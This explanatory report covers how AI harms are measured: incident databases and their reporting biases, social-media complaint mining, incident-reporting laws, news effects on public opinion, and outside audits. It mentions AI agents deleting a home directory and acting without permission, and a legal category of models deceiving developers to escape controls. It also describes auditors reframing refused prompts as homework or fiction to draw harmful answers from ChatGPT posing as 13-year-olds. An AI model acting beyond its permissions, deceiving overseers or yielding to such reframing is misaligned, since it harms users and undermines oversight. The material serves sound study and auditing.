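Reading the entries is more useful than counting them. Richards and colleagues sorted all 962 incidents by who was harmed and who had built and used the system. Members of the public going about ordinary life, such as walking down a street or voting, were harmed in 39% of incidents, users of the system in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%, with many incidents in more than one group. The study found that some types of incident recur, including 41 Tesla crashes and a long series of scams that used deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). A safety engineer or regulator can use such a list to learn what to look for, even though the percentages describe only the incidents in the database.

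The study mainly examined what companies did after an incident. Since 2023 the database's editors have tried to tag official public responses from the organisations responsible. They had tagged 163 reports, attached to 48 incidents, but 97% of the reports did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many were remarks that a journalist or regulator had extracted, often blaming a customer or supplier. Others recorded the reactions of victims and politicians. The few that did meet the definition included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had begun posting racist messages within a day of its release, and a report by the operator of a security robot that had collided with a toddler. The companies promised to improve but did not explain what they had learned.

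Richards and colleagues also found that knowing who developed or operated a system did not bring more accountability. Incidents with no known developer or operator made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with tagged responses. Most of them involved deepfakes. At a New Jersey high school, for example, reports that students had circulated fake nude images of girls led to parents' meetings, a police investigation and calls for new laws, although the police recovered no images. Timing may explain part of this pattern, since the editors started tagging responses just as deepfakes were becoming common. Still, the articles record who did what after an incident, and in what order, which no company publishes.

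Other researchers have pooled several databases to look for patterns of this kind. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) uses 9,705 entries from the AIID, the OECD's monitor and a collection called AIAAIC to classify how organisations respond to failures. It represents each entry by a single news article, usually the first, so later responses may be missing. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children from the same three sources. It acknowledges that every case reached the data through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, seldom produce an event that anyone would report.

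Some harms are in the databases but hard to find. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for incidents affecting workers. The AIID had no way to filter for them, so Ledford downloaded 721 incidents, searched the articles for terms such as "hiring" and "firing", and read the matches. The search returned about 126 incidents, of which 57 concerned the effects of AI on work. All six incidents found with "scheduling" were relevant, compared with 11 of the 33 found with "compensation". The search missed incidents whose articles used none of the chosen terms.

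The OECD's monitor had a "workers" label, which returned 600 American entries over 19 months. But the label covered both people whose jobs AI was changing and people under pressure to build AI, and 35% of the entries concerned future threats. The entries clustered in arts and entertainment, where Hollywood strikes had drawn heavy coverage. A policymaker could find 57 cases or 600, and get a strong impression that actors are in more danger than warehouse staff. Neither the counts nor that impression would be a sound basis for deciding where to send inspectors.

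### Why a rising count can hide a falling rate

A harm becomes a database entry only if somebody notices it, a journalist reports it, and an editor or a piece of software accepts the story. The effect of this filter is easiest to see as a multiplication:

reported incidents = uses × harm rate × chance of publication

The number of harms recorded in a database equals the number of uses multiplied by the harm rate (harms per use) and the chance of publication (the share of harms that end up in the database). Mengesha and colleagues identified these three factors, but a database shows only their product.

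Suppose people use an AI system 100 million times in one year and a database records 100 incidents. The next year, use doubles and the database records 150. Reports have risen by half, but this doesn't show that the system has become more dangerous, because use has also grown and the share of harms that get published may have changed. The table shows how the harm rate would have changed under different assumptions about publication.

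| Invented figures | Uses | Reports | Chance of publication | Actual harms | Harms per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Second year, same chance | 200 million | 150 | 10% | 1,500 | 7.5 |
| Second year, chance doubles | 200 million | 150 | 20% | 750 | 3.75 |
| Second year, chance falls by a quarter | 200 million | 150 | 7.5% | 2,000 | 10 |
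| Second year, chance halves | 200 million | 150 | 5% | 3,000 | 15 |

The same 150 reports are consistent with three different changes in the rate of harm per use. If the chance that a harm was reported stayed the same, the rate fell by a quarter. If journalists became twice as likely to cover a harm, it fell by more than 60%. If they lost interest and became half as likely to cover one, it rose by 50%.

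Booth (2026) reports in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 140 million to 300 million during 2024 alone, according to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues. Dividing AIID incidents by ChatGPT users would not give a meaningful incident rate, because the database also covers other AI systems, such as self-driving cars. But when use is growing this fast, a 50% rise in reports is poor evidence that the risk is rising.

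The chance that an incident is published has certainly changed, though it is hard to tell by how much. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, told Booth that the increase in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, describes an opposing effect in which a single failure becomes less newsworthy as AI becomes routine, and suggests that this effect is probably much larger. Coverage also varies by country and political climate.

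The suicide cases suggest that changes in attention can easily affect incident counts more than changes in the underlying harm do. Between 2024 and 2025, matching entries rose sixfold in the AIID, from two to 12, and almost tenfold in the OECD's monitor, from eight to 77. Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of harmful conversations rose only about 1.7-fold. If that estimate is roughly right, a harmful conversation became between three and six times as likely to generate an entry. This multiple could be well off, because the estimate is rough and the AIID count started at only two.

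Changes in the editors' work also affect the count. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) reports that the AIID took in fewer reports in 2022 because of a limitation in data collection, not because there were fewer incidents. The TIME article cites an eightfold rise since 2022 in reports of malicious uses of AI, such as scams. Unless the editors have since filled the gap, that comparison starts from an artificially low year. Some of the rise may therefore be spurious, although an increase that large is unlikely to be entirely so.

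The OECD tries to correct for growing interest in AI by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI events in the news. The OECD (2026) described the resulting share as stable in a conference talk in January 2026, and now describes it as falling on its website. Using this share is a sensible way to check whether incidents are rising only because newspapers write more about AI, but it doesn't measure risk per use, because the denominator is news events. A year with many product launches and a lot of stock market news could lower the share even if every system became more harmful.

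Another weakness of shares of coverage is that one theme's share can fall merely because another's has grown, since the shares must add up to 100%. This affects the findings of the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*. The paper sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and finds that some take a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and some come and go. If 20 of 100 entries concern privacy, and a scandal then adds 100 entries about deepfakes, privacy falls from 20% to 10% of the total even though no privacy problem has gone away. The themes are a good guide to which subjects journalists are covering and which they may be neglecting.

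Ranking companies by their number of incidents fails for similar reasons. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents from three databases with the risks that listed companies disclose to investors. OpenAI, which was outside the main sample, had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's owner. Its products may be unusually dangerous, or the count may be high because many people use them and reporters watch the company closely. According to the study, the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. A small firm with a much more dangerous product may not appear in them.

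It is also often unclear which company an incident should be attributed to. More than a third of the AIID's incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, according to Booth. Atherton points out that when a scam spreads on Facebook, Meta gets the blame in the news, but the reports don't identify the tool that produced the fake video. A ranking of companies by incidents would count the scam against Meta but not against the tool's maker.

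### Collecting harms from social media

Researchers can avoid relying on journalists by collecting complaints that people post online. Rowe and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 on 1,000 Reddit forums. A language model picked out the 575,000 posts that described harm from AI or serious distress about it. The model then summarised each post and used the summaries to build a list of 12 broad kinds of harm with 47 subdivisions.

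The list includes things that rarely make the news. Delivery drivers complained about unpredictable pay algorithms, and other users described grief when a company withdrew or altered an AI companion. One person found that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, had deleted an entire home directory. Posts about agents acting without permission rose sharply in early 2026. The researchers compared their list with an expert classification of 24 AI risks and found that the list fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three. One of the three was the concentration of power, which few people experience as a personal incident.

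This method is also selective, because Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, as Rowe and colleagues note. A post may be mistaken or invented. User frustration, much of it about routine faults, was by far the most common category, at 45% of posts. Two researchers checked 50 posts that the software had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Their scores imply that 15 of the accepted posts did not describe an AI harm and that one of the rejected posts did. The software rejected about five million posts, so at a rate of one in 50 it would have missed around 100,000 that described a harm.

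The 575,000 posts are about a tenth of those collected, but this share can't be read as a rate because Rowe and colleagues chose the 1,000 forums with the highest proportions of posts about AI harm. They based that choice on posts from May and June 2026, the last two months of the period. Forums where the subject had recently become common were therefore more likely to be included than forums where interest had faded, which would produce some upward trend by itself. The sharp rise in complaints about agents is more credible because it clearly exceeds the growth of the whole collection and coincides with the release of new agent products.

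Social media can therefore reveal a new kind of harm before journalists write about it. To learn how common the harm is, researchers would have to survey a representative sample of people or examine usage records.

### Making companies report

Requiring companies by law to report harms can make those harms more likely to be recorded. The longest-running example in AI began in 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver assistance system had been in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The agency publishes the reports with some details removed. Mengesha and colleagues put vehicle crash filings in their top class of evidence because analysts can count harms directly from them instead of estimating the number from the news.

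Even here, comparisons between companies can mislead. The regulator warns that some cars transmit crash data to the manufacturer automatically, while other manufacturers may hear of a crash only if a customer complains. A company with better-connected cars will report more crashes and can look less safe. The order also doesn't collect how far the vehicles have driven, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate crash rates. Outsiders can work out a crash rate for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, because the company publishes its mileage.

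For the most advanced AI models, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has required developers since January 2026 to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The term has a narrow meaning. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if it results in death or injury;
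- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The invented case of the woman told to stop her medication would not normally fall under any of these, and neither would most of the incidents in the AIID. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary in anonymous, aggregated form, but the public will not see the individual reports. New York's RAISE Act, which also starts in 2027, is similarly narrow.

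Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to tell national authorities about serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to someone's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, and less time for deaths and the most serious disruptions. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes uses in hiring, education and access to essential services. An ordinary chatbot is not automatically high-risk, but Article 55 places a separate reporting duty on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

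The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of the 2026 amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original general date was 2 August 2026. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so its reporting duty should in practice begin on the new dates too.

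National authorities will receive many of the reports, while the European Commission's AI Office will receive some serious incident reports under the wider powers that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the reports. Regulators will learn of many more incidents from one year to the next simply because the law has changed, but researchers outside government may see little difference.

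Companies could share their records voluntarily, but they have a strong reason not to. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) observes that a frank written account of how a product hurt someone is what a plaintiff's lawyer would want to find. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute to a shared pool of incidents, but concedes that after eight years this has not happened as intended. McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, where sharing is better established and political resistance is weaker. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define a much wider range of AI incidents and seeks to open a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports.

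## How does news coverage shape what people believe about AI harm?

News stories about AI failures reach many people who will never experience one. Researchers study this coverage by classifying thousands of articles to see which harms they describe, and by showing people different stories to see whether their beliefs change.

### Which harms the news describes

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) compared English-language coverage in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched GDELT, a large index of online news, for 40 terms connected with AI and kept the links to recognised news outlets. Because of paywalls and dead pages, they could retrieve only 31,252 of 178,172 articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the articles that described an effect of AI and summarised each negative effect. It found 36,793 negative effects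 in 12,385 articles, about 40% of those retrieved.

GPT-4o then sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. To check the sorting, the researchers labelled 300 harms by hand, and the model scored 0.90 against their labels, where 1 is a perfect match. The table shows four of the categories, and one article can count in several.

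| Share of articles on AI harm that mention | US | UK | Australia | South Africa | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.8% | 34.5% | 44.6% | 28.9% | 25.1% |
| Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks | 31.1% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 32.5% | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 21.2% | 20.5% | 24.2% | 15.5% | 25.9% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 21.9% | 18.9% | 16.4% | 15.4% |

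The differences are statistically significant, but the test treats every article as independent, and articles from the same outlet are not. Of the 105 outlets, 69 were American and 36 were from the other five countries, so one editor's interests could look like a national pattern. Allaham and colleagues list Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider as the largest American sources, which may help explain why economic harm ranks so high in American coverage.

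The researchers also grouped the American articles by each outlet's politics, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Outlets rated "right" mentioned economic and environmental harm in 26% of their articles on AI harm, compared with 37% for "left" outlets and 40% for "right-center" ones. "Right" outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36% of these articles, compared with 25% for "left" outlets. These figures are rough because the "right" group contained only about 460 articles.

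The same category could also contain very different complaints. Under discrimination, left-leaning outlets described mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and a woman who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her after a facial recognition match. Right-leaning outlets described Google's Gemini portraying America's founding fathers as people of colour, and chatbots biased against conservatives. Readers of both kinds of outlet could therefore worry about biased AI but disagree about who it harms.

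### What changes when people read different stories

Coverage could change beliefs by drawing attention to one danger and away from another. In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" and discuss present risks. The essay *Big bang, low bar* examines this demand. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether doomsday stories have this effect in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants five headlines with opening lines about existential risk, present harms, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent.

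The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline after correction for multiple tests. The drop did not appear in the larger third experiment. Even after reading about extinction, participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

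The headlines only slightly changed beliefs about the danger they described, but people read them only once, and months of coverage might do more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, adds that the result doesn't show whether talk of extinction diverts funding or regulators' attention, which could happen even if the public's priorities stayed the same.

A vivid case may also affect people's estimates of how common a failure is. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, gave people articles based on real news stories. One was about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas, whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after the state recalculated her needs. Half the readers were told that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The two groups then rated how likely another algorithm or another person,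 respectively, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

Longoni and colleagues found similar gaps with other stories, in a sample matched to the American population and among people who worked or had trained in technology. The gap persisted when they told readers that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations were wrong on average. It disappeared when they explained that the algorithms or people doing this work had little in common. This suggests that readers normally assume algorithms are similar and so treat one failure as evidence about the rest.

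In these comparisons, people generalise more from an algorithm's mistake than from a person's. But everyone read about a failure, so the results don't show how much a story raises anyone's estimate of the failure rate. Generalising may also be reasonable. If two states buy the same software, an error in one is good evidence of a problem in the other.

A serious accident may leave most people's opinion of a technology unchanged. *Does non-motorists' safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change* reports a survey carried out after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Of 726 respondents, 36% said their opinion of such cars had become more negative, 61% said it had not changed and 3% said it had improved. Among people who knew a lot about these cars from the news, 30% had a more negative opinion than before, compared with 55% of those who knew little. Enthusiasts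 may follow the news more closely, so this difference doesn't show that coverage reassures people.

Reporters also choose whom to quote. The closest test of this choice's effect is a field experiment by Margalit and Raviv, summarised by King's College London. In 2023 they paid about 1,500 American online workers to rate the tone of eight expert comments. One group read seven hopeful comments about AI and one critical one, another read seven critical and one hopeful, and the rest read comments about fashion. The AI comments all came from the same survey of experts, so the two AI groups differed only in the selection they saw.

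Four to seven days later, in what looked like an unrelated survey, the workers gave their views on using algorithms in government. Support for letting AI decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building was 12 percentage points higher among those who had read the hopeful selection, and 8 points lower among those who had read the critical one, than among the fashion group. Views on parole hardly changed, and the average effect across all the policies was small. Still, this is good evidence that choosing which experts to quote can affect opinion for at least several days.

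### What Americans tell pollsters

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys on AI, all of which recruited people at random. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up to answer because they can be badly biased. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, but the size of the gap depended on the question and the answer options.

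- Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited: 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer.
- Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% more good than harm.
- In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% a positive one.
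- In a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, nearly four in ten said that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor. Only 9% took the positive view.
- Ipsos found that 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

In October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival". That 73% could include people who think extinction is very unlikely but are still somewhat concerned about it. The same poll found much more worry about people using AI to harm others, which fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about nearer dangers.

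### Did the news cause the concern?

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Over the following months, millions of people tried it, newspapers covered it heavily, and prominent scientists and executives warned about AI. A yearly poll cannot separate the effects of these changes.

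Pew's figure then stayed between 50% and 52%, while the news-based count in the AI Incident Database kept rising through 2024. This suggests that not every new story about harm makes the public more worried. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled, especially among young adults, so even the direction of public opinion can depend on which survey question one follows.

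People's beliefs can also shape the news they see, because worried people may seek out alarming stories and editors may supply them. Politics may also affect what people believe. Margalit and Raviv found no significant difference in early 2023 between Democrats' and Republicans' views on using AI in government. By September 2026, 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The two surveys asked different questions, but a gap this wide suggests that people may now take cues from their party as well as from the news.

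Direct experience is the most obvious rival explanation. People may distrust AI because a chatbot misled them or their employer replaced a colleague with AI. In *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, Landymore writes that Americans are turning against AI "despite, or perhaps because, they're using chatbots more than ever".

Experiments so far give little support to this causal explanation. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, randomly divided 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts into a group encouraged to use it for three work tasks and a group told not to. Those encouraged to use it became more positive about AI and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity, and were no more afraid for their own jobs. Margalit and Raviv also varied whether an algorithm or a person assigned the workers in their study to a better- or worse-paid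 job. Workers assigned by an algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, but their views on AI in government did not change, even when the algorithm had turned them down for the better-paid job.

Both experiments took place in 2023, and neither exposed people to serious or lasting harm. They make it unlikely that brief, ordinary use explains the concern, but they cannot rule out the effect of losing a job or watching a relative become dependent on a chatbot.

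Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that Americans were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. Over the next 20 years, 40% expected AI to affect society negatively and 16% positively, compared with 31% and 23% for themselves. People might well answer this way if they judged their own prospects from experience and the country's from the news. They might also just be more hopeful about themselves. Researchers could test these explanations better by recording what a group of people read over several months and repeatedly asking them about AI.

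### Does the press exaggerate harm or overlook it?

Some critics argue that the press makes rare failures look common. *Expressing uncertainty in Human-Robot interaction* recounts Elon Musk's argument that disproportionate coverage of a fatal crash involving an autonomous car could discourage people from adopting such cars, and so lead to more deaths caused by human drivers. This argument holds only if the cars are safer than human drivers, and people still disagree about how to measure their safety.

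Longoni and colleagues' results give the critics some support, since readers did generalise from single failures. Studies of tone are less clear. *The guarded engagement loop* describes a large study of headlines worldwide. Most were neutral, and more of the rest were negative than positive. In richer countries, about 24% were negative. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) describes a "cautionary bias" in North American news compared with news elsewhere.

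But a negative story can be accurate. To show that the news exaggerates a harm, researchers would have to compare the amount of coverage with how often the harm happens. Databases built from news reports don't measure that frequency. In 2025, coverage of chatbots and suicide outpaced the estimated harm, but journalists may have been either covering the subject too much or catching up after neglecting it.

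Other critics say that the press repeats companies' claims and misses harms that build up slowly. This could be true even if the press also exaggerates crashes. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 study of British coverage titled *An industry-led debate*. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* examined 90 newspaper articles about AI in health, mostly British, and found 78 hopeful, eight balanced and four negative. These studies support the criticism that coverage is too optimistic, but both predate ChatGPT, and the second covers health, where new tools promise obvious benefits.

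The evidence on slow harms is mixed. Allaham and colleagues found that only 9% of articles about AI harm mentioned over-reliance on AI, unsafe use or loss of human control over decisions, the smallest share of any category. This category would include a person following a chatbot's bad medical advice. Their sample ended in October 2024, before the Raine family's lawsuit, so the share may have risen since.

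On the other hand, economic and environmental harm, which is among the most diffuse kinds, was one of the two most common subjects in every country except Israel. But the totals combine articles that predict harm, such as mass unemployment, with articles that document it, such as a layoff, so they do not show how much of this coverage concerned harm that had already happened.

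## What can outsiders learn by testing a system without the company's help?

Failures mostly reach reporters and incident databases after someone has complained. Outsiders can also look for failures by using a system as a customer would and recording its responses. Such a test is an outside audit if it has a clear question or standard and the company neither helps nor consents. The auditor normally has black-box access, which means they can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. NPR's propaganda test and Cantor and colleagues' test of suicide questions were both outside audits.

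### From matched applicants to matched accounts

The method comes from tests for discrimination in housing and jobs. After Congress banned racial discrimination in housing in 1968, fair housing groups sent pairs of testers, one Black and one white, who gave a letting agent the same details about their income, family and needs. In 1977 the US housing department ran 3,264 such tests in 40 metropolitan areas. One pair proves little, because someone else may have taken the flat between the two visits. Over thousands of pairs these chance differences even out, and if agents still offer the white testers more homes, race is the most likely reason.

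Two testers are never exactly alike, and a tester who knows the purpose of the test may behave differently. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) avoided both problems by sending nearly 5,000 invented CVs with randomly assigned names to employers in Boston and Chicago. Employers responded to 9.65% of the CVs with names common among white Americans, such as Emily, and 6.45% of those with names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha. Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the difference. Some employers may have inferred social class as well as race from the names, and the experiment covered only the first step in hiring.

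This kind of test works even better on algorithms than on employers, because a tester can send two requests that differ by a single word and repeat them thousands of times. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) adapted the approach to websites and described five designs.

| Design | What the auditor does | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the system's source code | Companies keep code secret, and code alone rarely shows how a system will treat real data |
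| User survey | Asks people what they saw and did | People misremember, and nobody assigned them at random to different conditions |
| Scraping | Uses a program to request many pages and save the results | The program may not see what a logged-in user sees, and it often breaks the site's terms |
| Sock-puppet accounts | Poses as particular kinds of user | Invented users may not behave like real ones, and they put false information into the system |
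| Recruited users | Pays or persuades real people to run tests or share what they see | Recruits may be unusual people, and the auditor has less control |

In 2015, ProPublica scraped the prices of an online tutoring course sold by the Princeton Review. Its reporters entered every American ZIP code on the company's website and got prices from $6,600 to $8,400. Asian Americans were nearly twice as likely as other people to live where the company quoted a higher price. The company said it set prices by region, without regard to race. The scrape showed what the website would charge in each place, but not who had bought the course.

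Sock-puppet accounts let an auditor change one trait of a user and see how the system's output changes. Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta (2015) simulated 1,000 web users, set half to male and half to female in Google's advertising settings, and had them all visit job sites. Google then showed an advertisement for a coaching service for highly paid executives 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. The experiment showed that the gender setting changed the advertisements, but not whether Google's software, the advertiser's instructions or competing advertisers' bids were responsible. The simulated users also had no browsing history beyond the sites the researchers sent them to.

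Outside researchers can recruit real users to test how a system treats people with existing account histories. Anikó Hannák and colleagues (2013) paid 200 people to run a set list of Google searches and ran the same searches at the same moment from fresh accounts. Results can differ between two identical accounts for reasons unrelated to the user, so the researchers used the fresh accounts to measure this background variation and subtracted it. They attributed the remaining differences, in 11.7% of the results, to personalisation.

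Later surveys kept most of the list. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research organisation, added tests through a programming interface when it set out methods for regulators. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), a survey with the same title as the 2014 paper, stresses that content selected by algorithms changes constantly and soon disappears, so an auditor who doesn't save a result may never see it again. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of 62 audits, presents auditing as a diagnostic tool within a broader effort to make algorithms more just.

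### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The best-known outside audit of a commercial AI product is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. Because the standard collections of test photographs contained mostly light-skinned faces, they assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and labelled each by gender and skin type.

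Microsoft's software guessed wrong for 6.3% of the portraits overall, but for one in five of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. The other two products did worse, by a margin that became clear only when the results were broken down by subgroup.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results the next year as *Actionable Auditing*. They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

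| Share of wrong guesses | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions and improved a great deal by the second. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, were about as bad in 2018 as the other three had been in 2017. The timing is consistent with public embarrassment having led the three companies to fix their software, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The second audit also used the same portraits as the first, so a company could have tuned its software to do well on faces like these without improving as much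 on others. Still, the two audits show that a large reduction in errors was possible within about a year.

Amazon objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of its software, and that guessing a person's gender is a different task from identifying them. The second point is correct but limited. A 31% error rate in guessing gender doesn't mean that police using the software would identify the wrong woman 31% of the time. In June 2020 IBM abandoned general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Both announcements came during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so the audits were only part of the reason for them.

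### Forty-nine harmful answers out of 120

In October 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm tested ChatGPT by using sock-puppet accounts to pose as children. This is the group that estimated the number of Grok's sexualised images, and until this year it was called the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It published the ChatGPT findings in *Safety Not Found*. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the procedure in some detail.

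The researchers set up four free ChatGPT accounts, in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. Each gave the user's age as 13 and was linked to a parent's account. Between 13 and 16 October, they asked every account the same 30 questions, starting a new conversation each time. Ten questions were about eating disorders, ten about substance abuse, and ten about suicide and self-harm. The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful.

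That is a rate of 41%. Since a chatbot's replies vary by chance, a repeat of the test would probably give a slightly different number. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error:

standard error = √(0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.045

95% interval = 0.41 ± 1.96 × 0.045 ≈ 0.32 to 0.50

If researchers repeated a test like this many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. So the true rate plausibly lies between 32% and 50%. That rate applies to questions and accounts like the ones tested, not to ordinary teenagers' conversations, because the testers deliberately chose difficult questions.

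To estimate how often 13-year-olds get harmful answers in ordinary use, a researcher would also need to know how often they ask questions like those in the test. If one in every 1,000 of their messages resembles the test questions, and 41% of those get a harmful answer, then about one message in 2,400 gets a harmful answer. If only one in 100,000 does, the figure is about one in 240,000. Both frequencies are invented, and the test provides no evidence for choosing between them. Running a million more simulated questions would make the interval around the 41% very narrow, but it wouldn't show how often children ask such questions.

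Even for the narrower rate, the interval is probably too tight. The formula assumes the 120 answers are independent, but they came from 30 questions asked four times each. If ChatGPT tends to answer a question the same way on every account, the three repeats add little information about how it would answer other questions the testers might have written. In the extreme case, where all four accounts always get the same verdict, the test has only 30 independent results and the interval runs from about 23% to 58%.

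Splitting the sample increases the uncertainty further. Of the answers about eating disorders, 20 of 40 (50%) were harmful, compared with 29 of 80 (36%) for the other two subjects. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) calls the eating disorder results particularly concerning. They may be, given what some of the answers contained, but a gap of 14 percentage points between groups this small could easily arise by chance.

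The group's higher figure, 82%, is the share of tests that produced at least one harmful answer, however many safe answers came first. Its researchers went back to the 71 answers they had judged safe and spent up to 20 more minutes on each, often presenting the question as homework, research or fiction. They got a harmful answer in 49 of the 71 (69%), which brought the total to 98 of 120. Because they retried only the safe answers, the figure could not have gone down. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) wrongly describes the result as the share of harmful responses doubling to 82%.

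Persistence has a large effect on a measure like this. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one attempt in ten, a tester who makes ten independent attempts will get at least one harmful answer about 65% of the time. This matters much more for a teenager who keeps rephrasing a question than for one who asks once. When OpenAI paused the Irish account partway through the second round, the researchers cautiously counted the unfinished attempts as safe.

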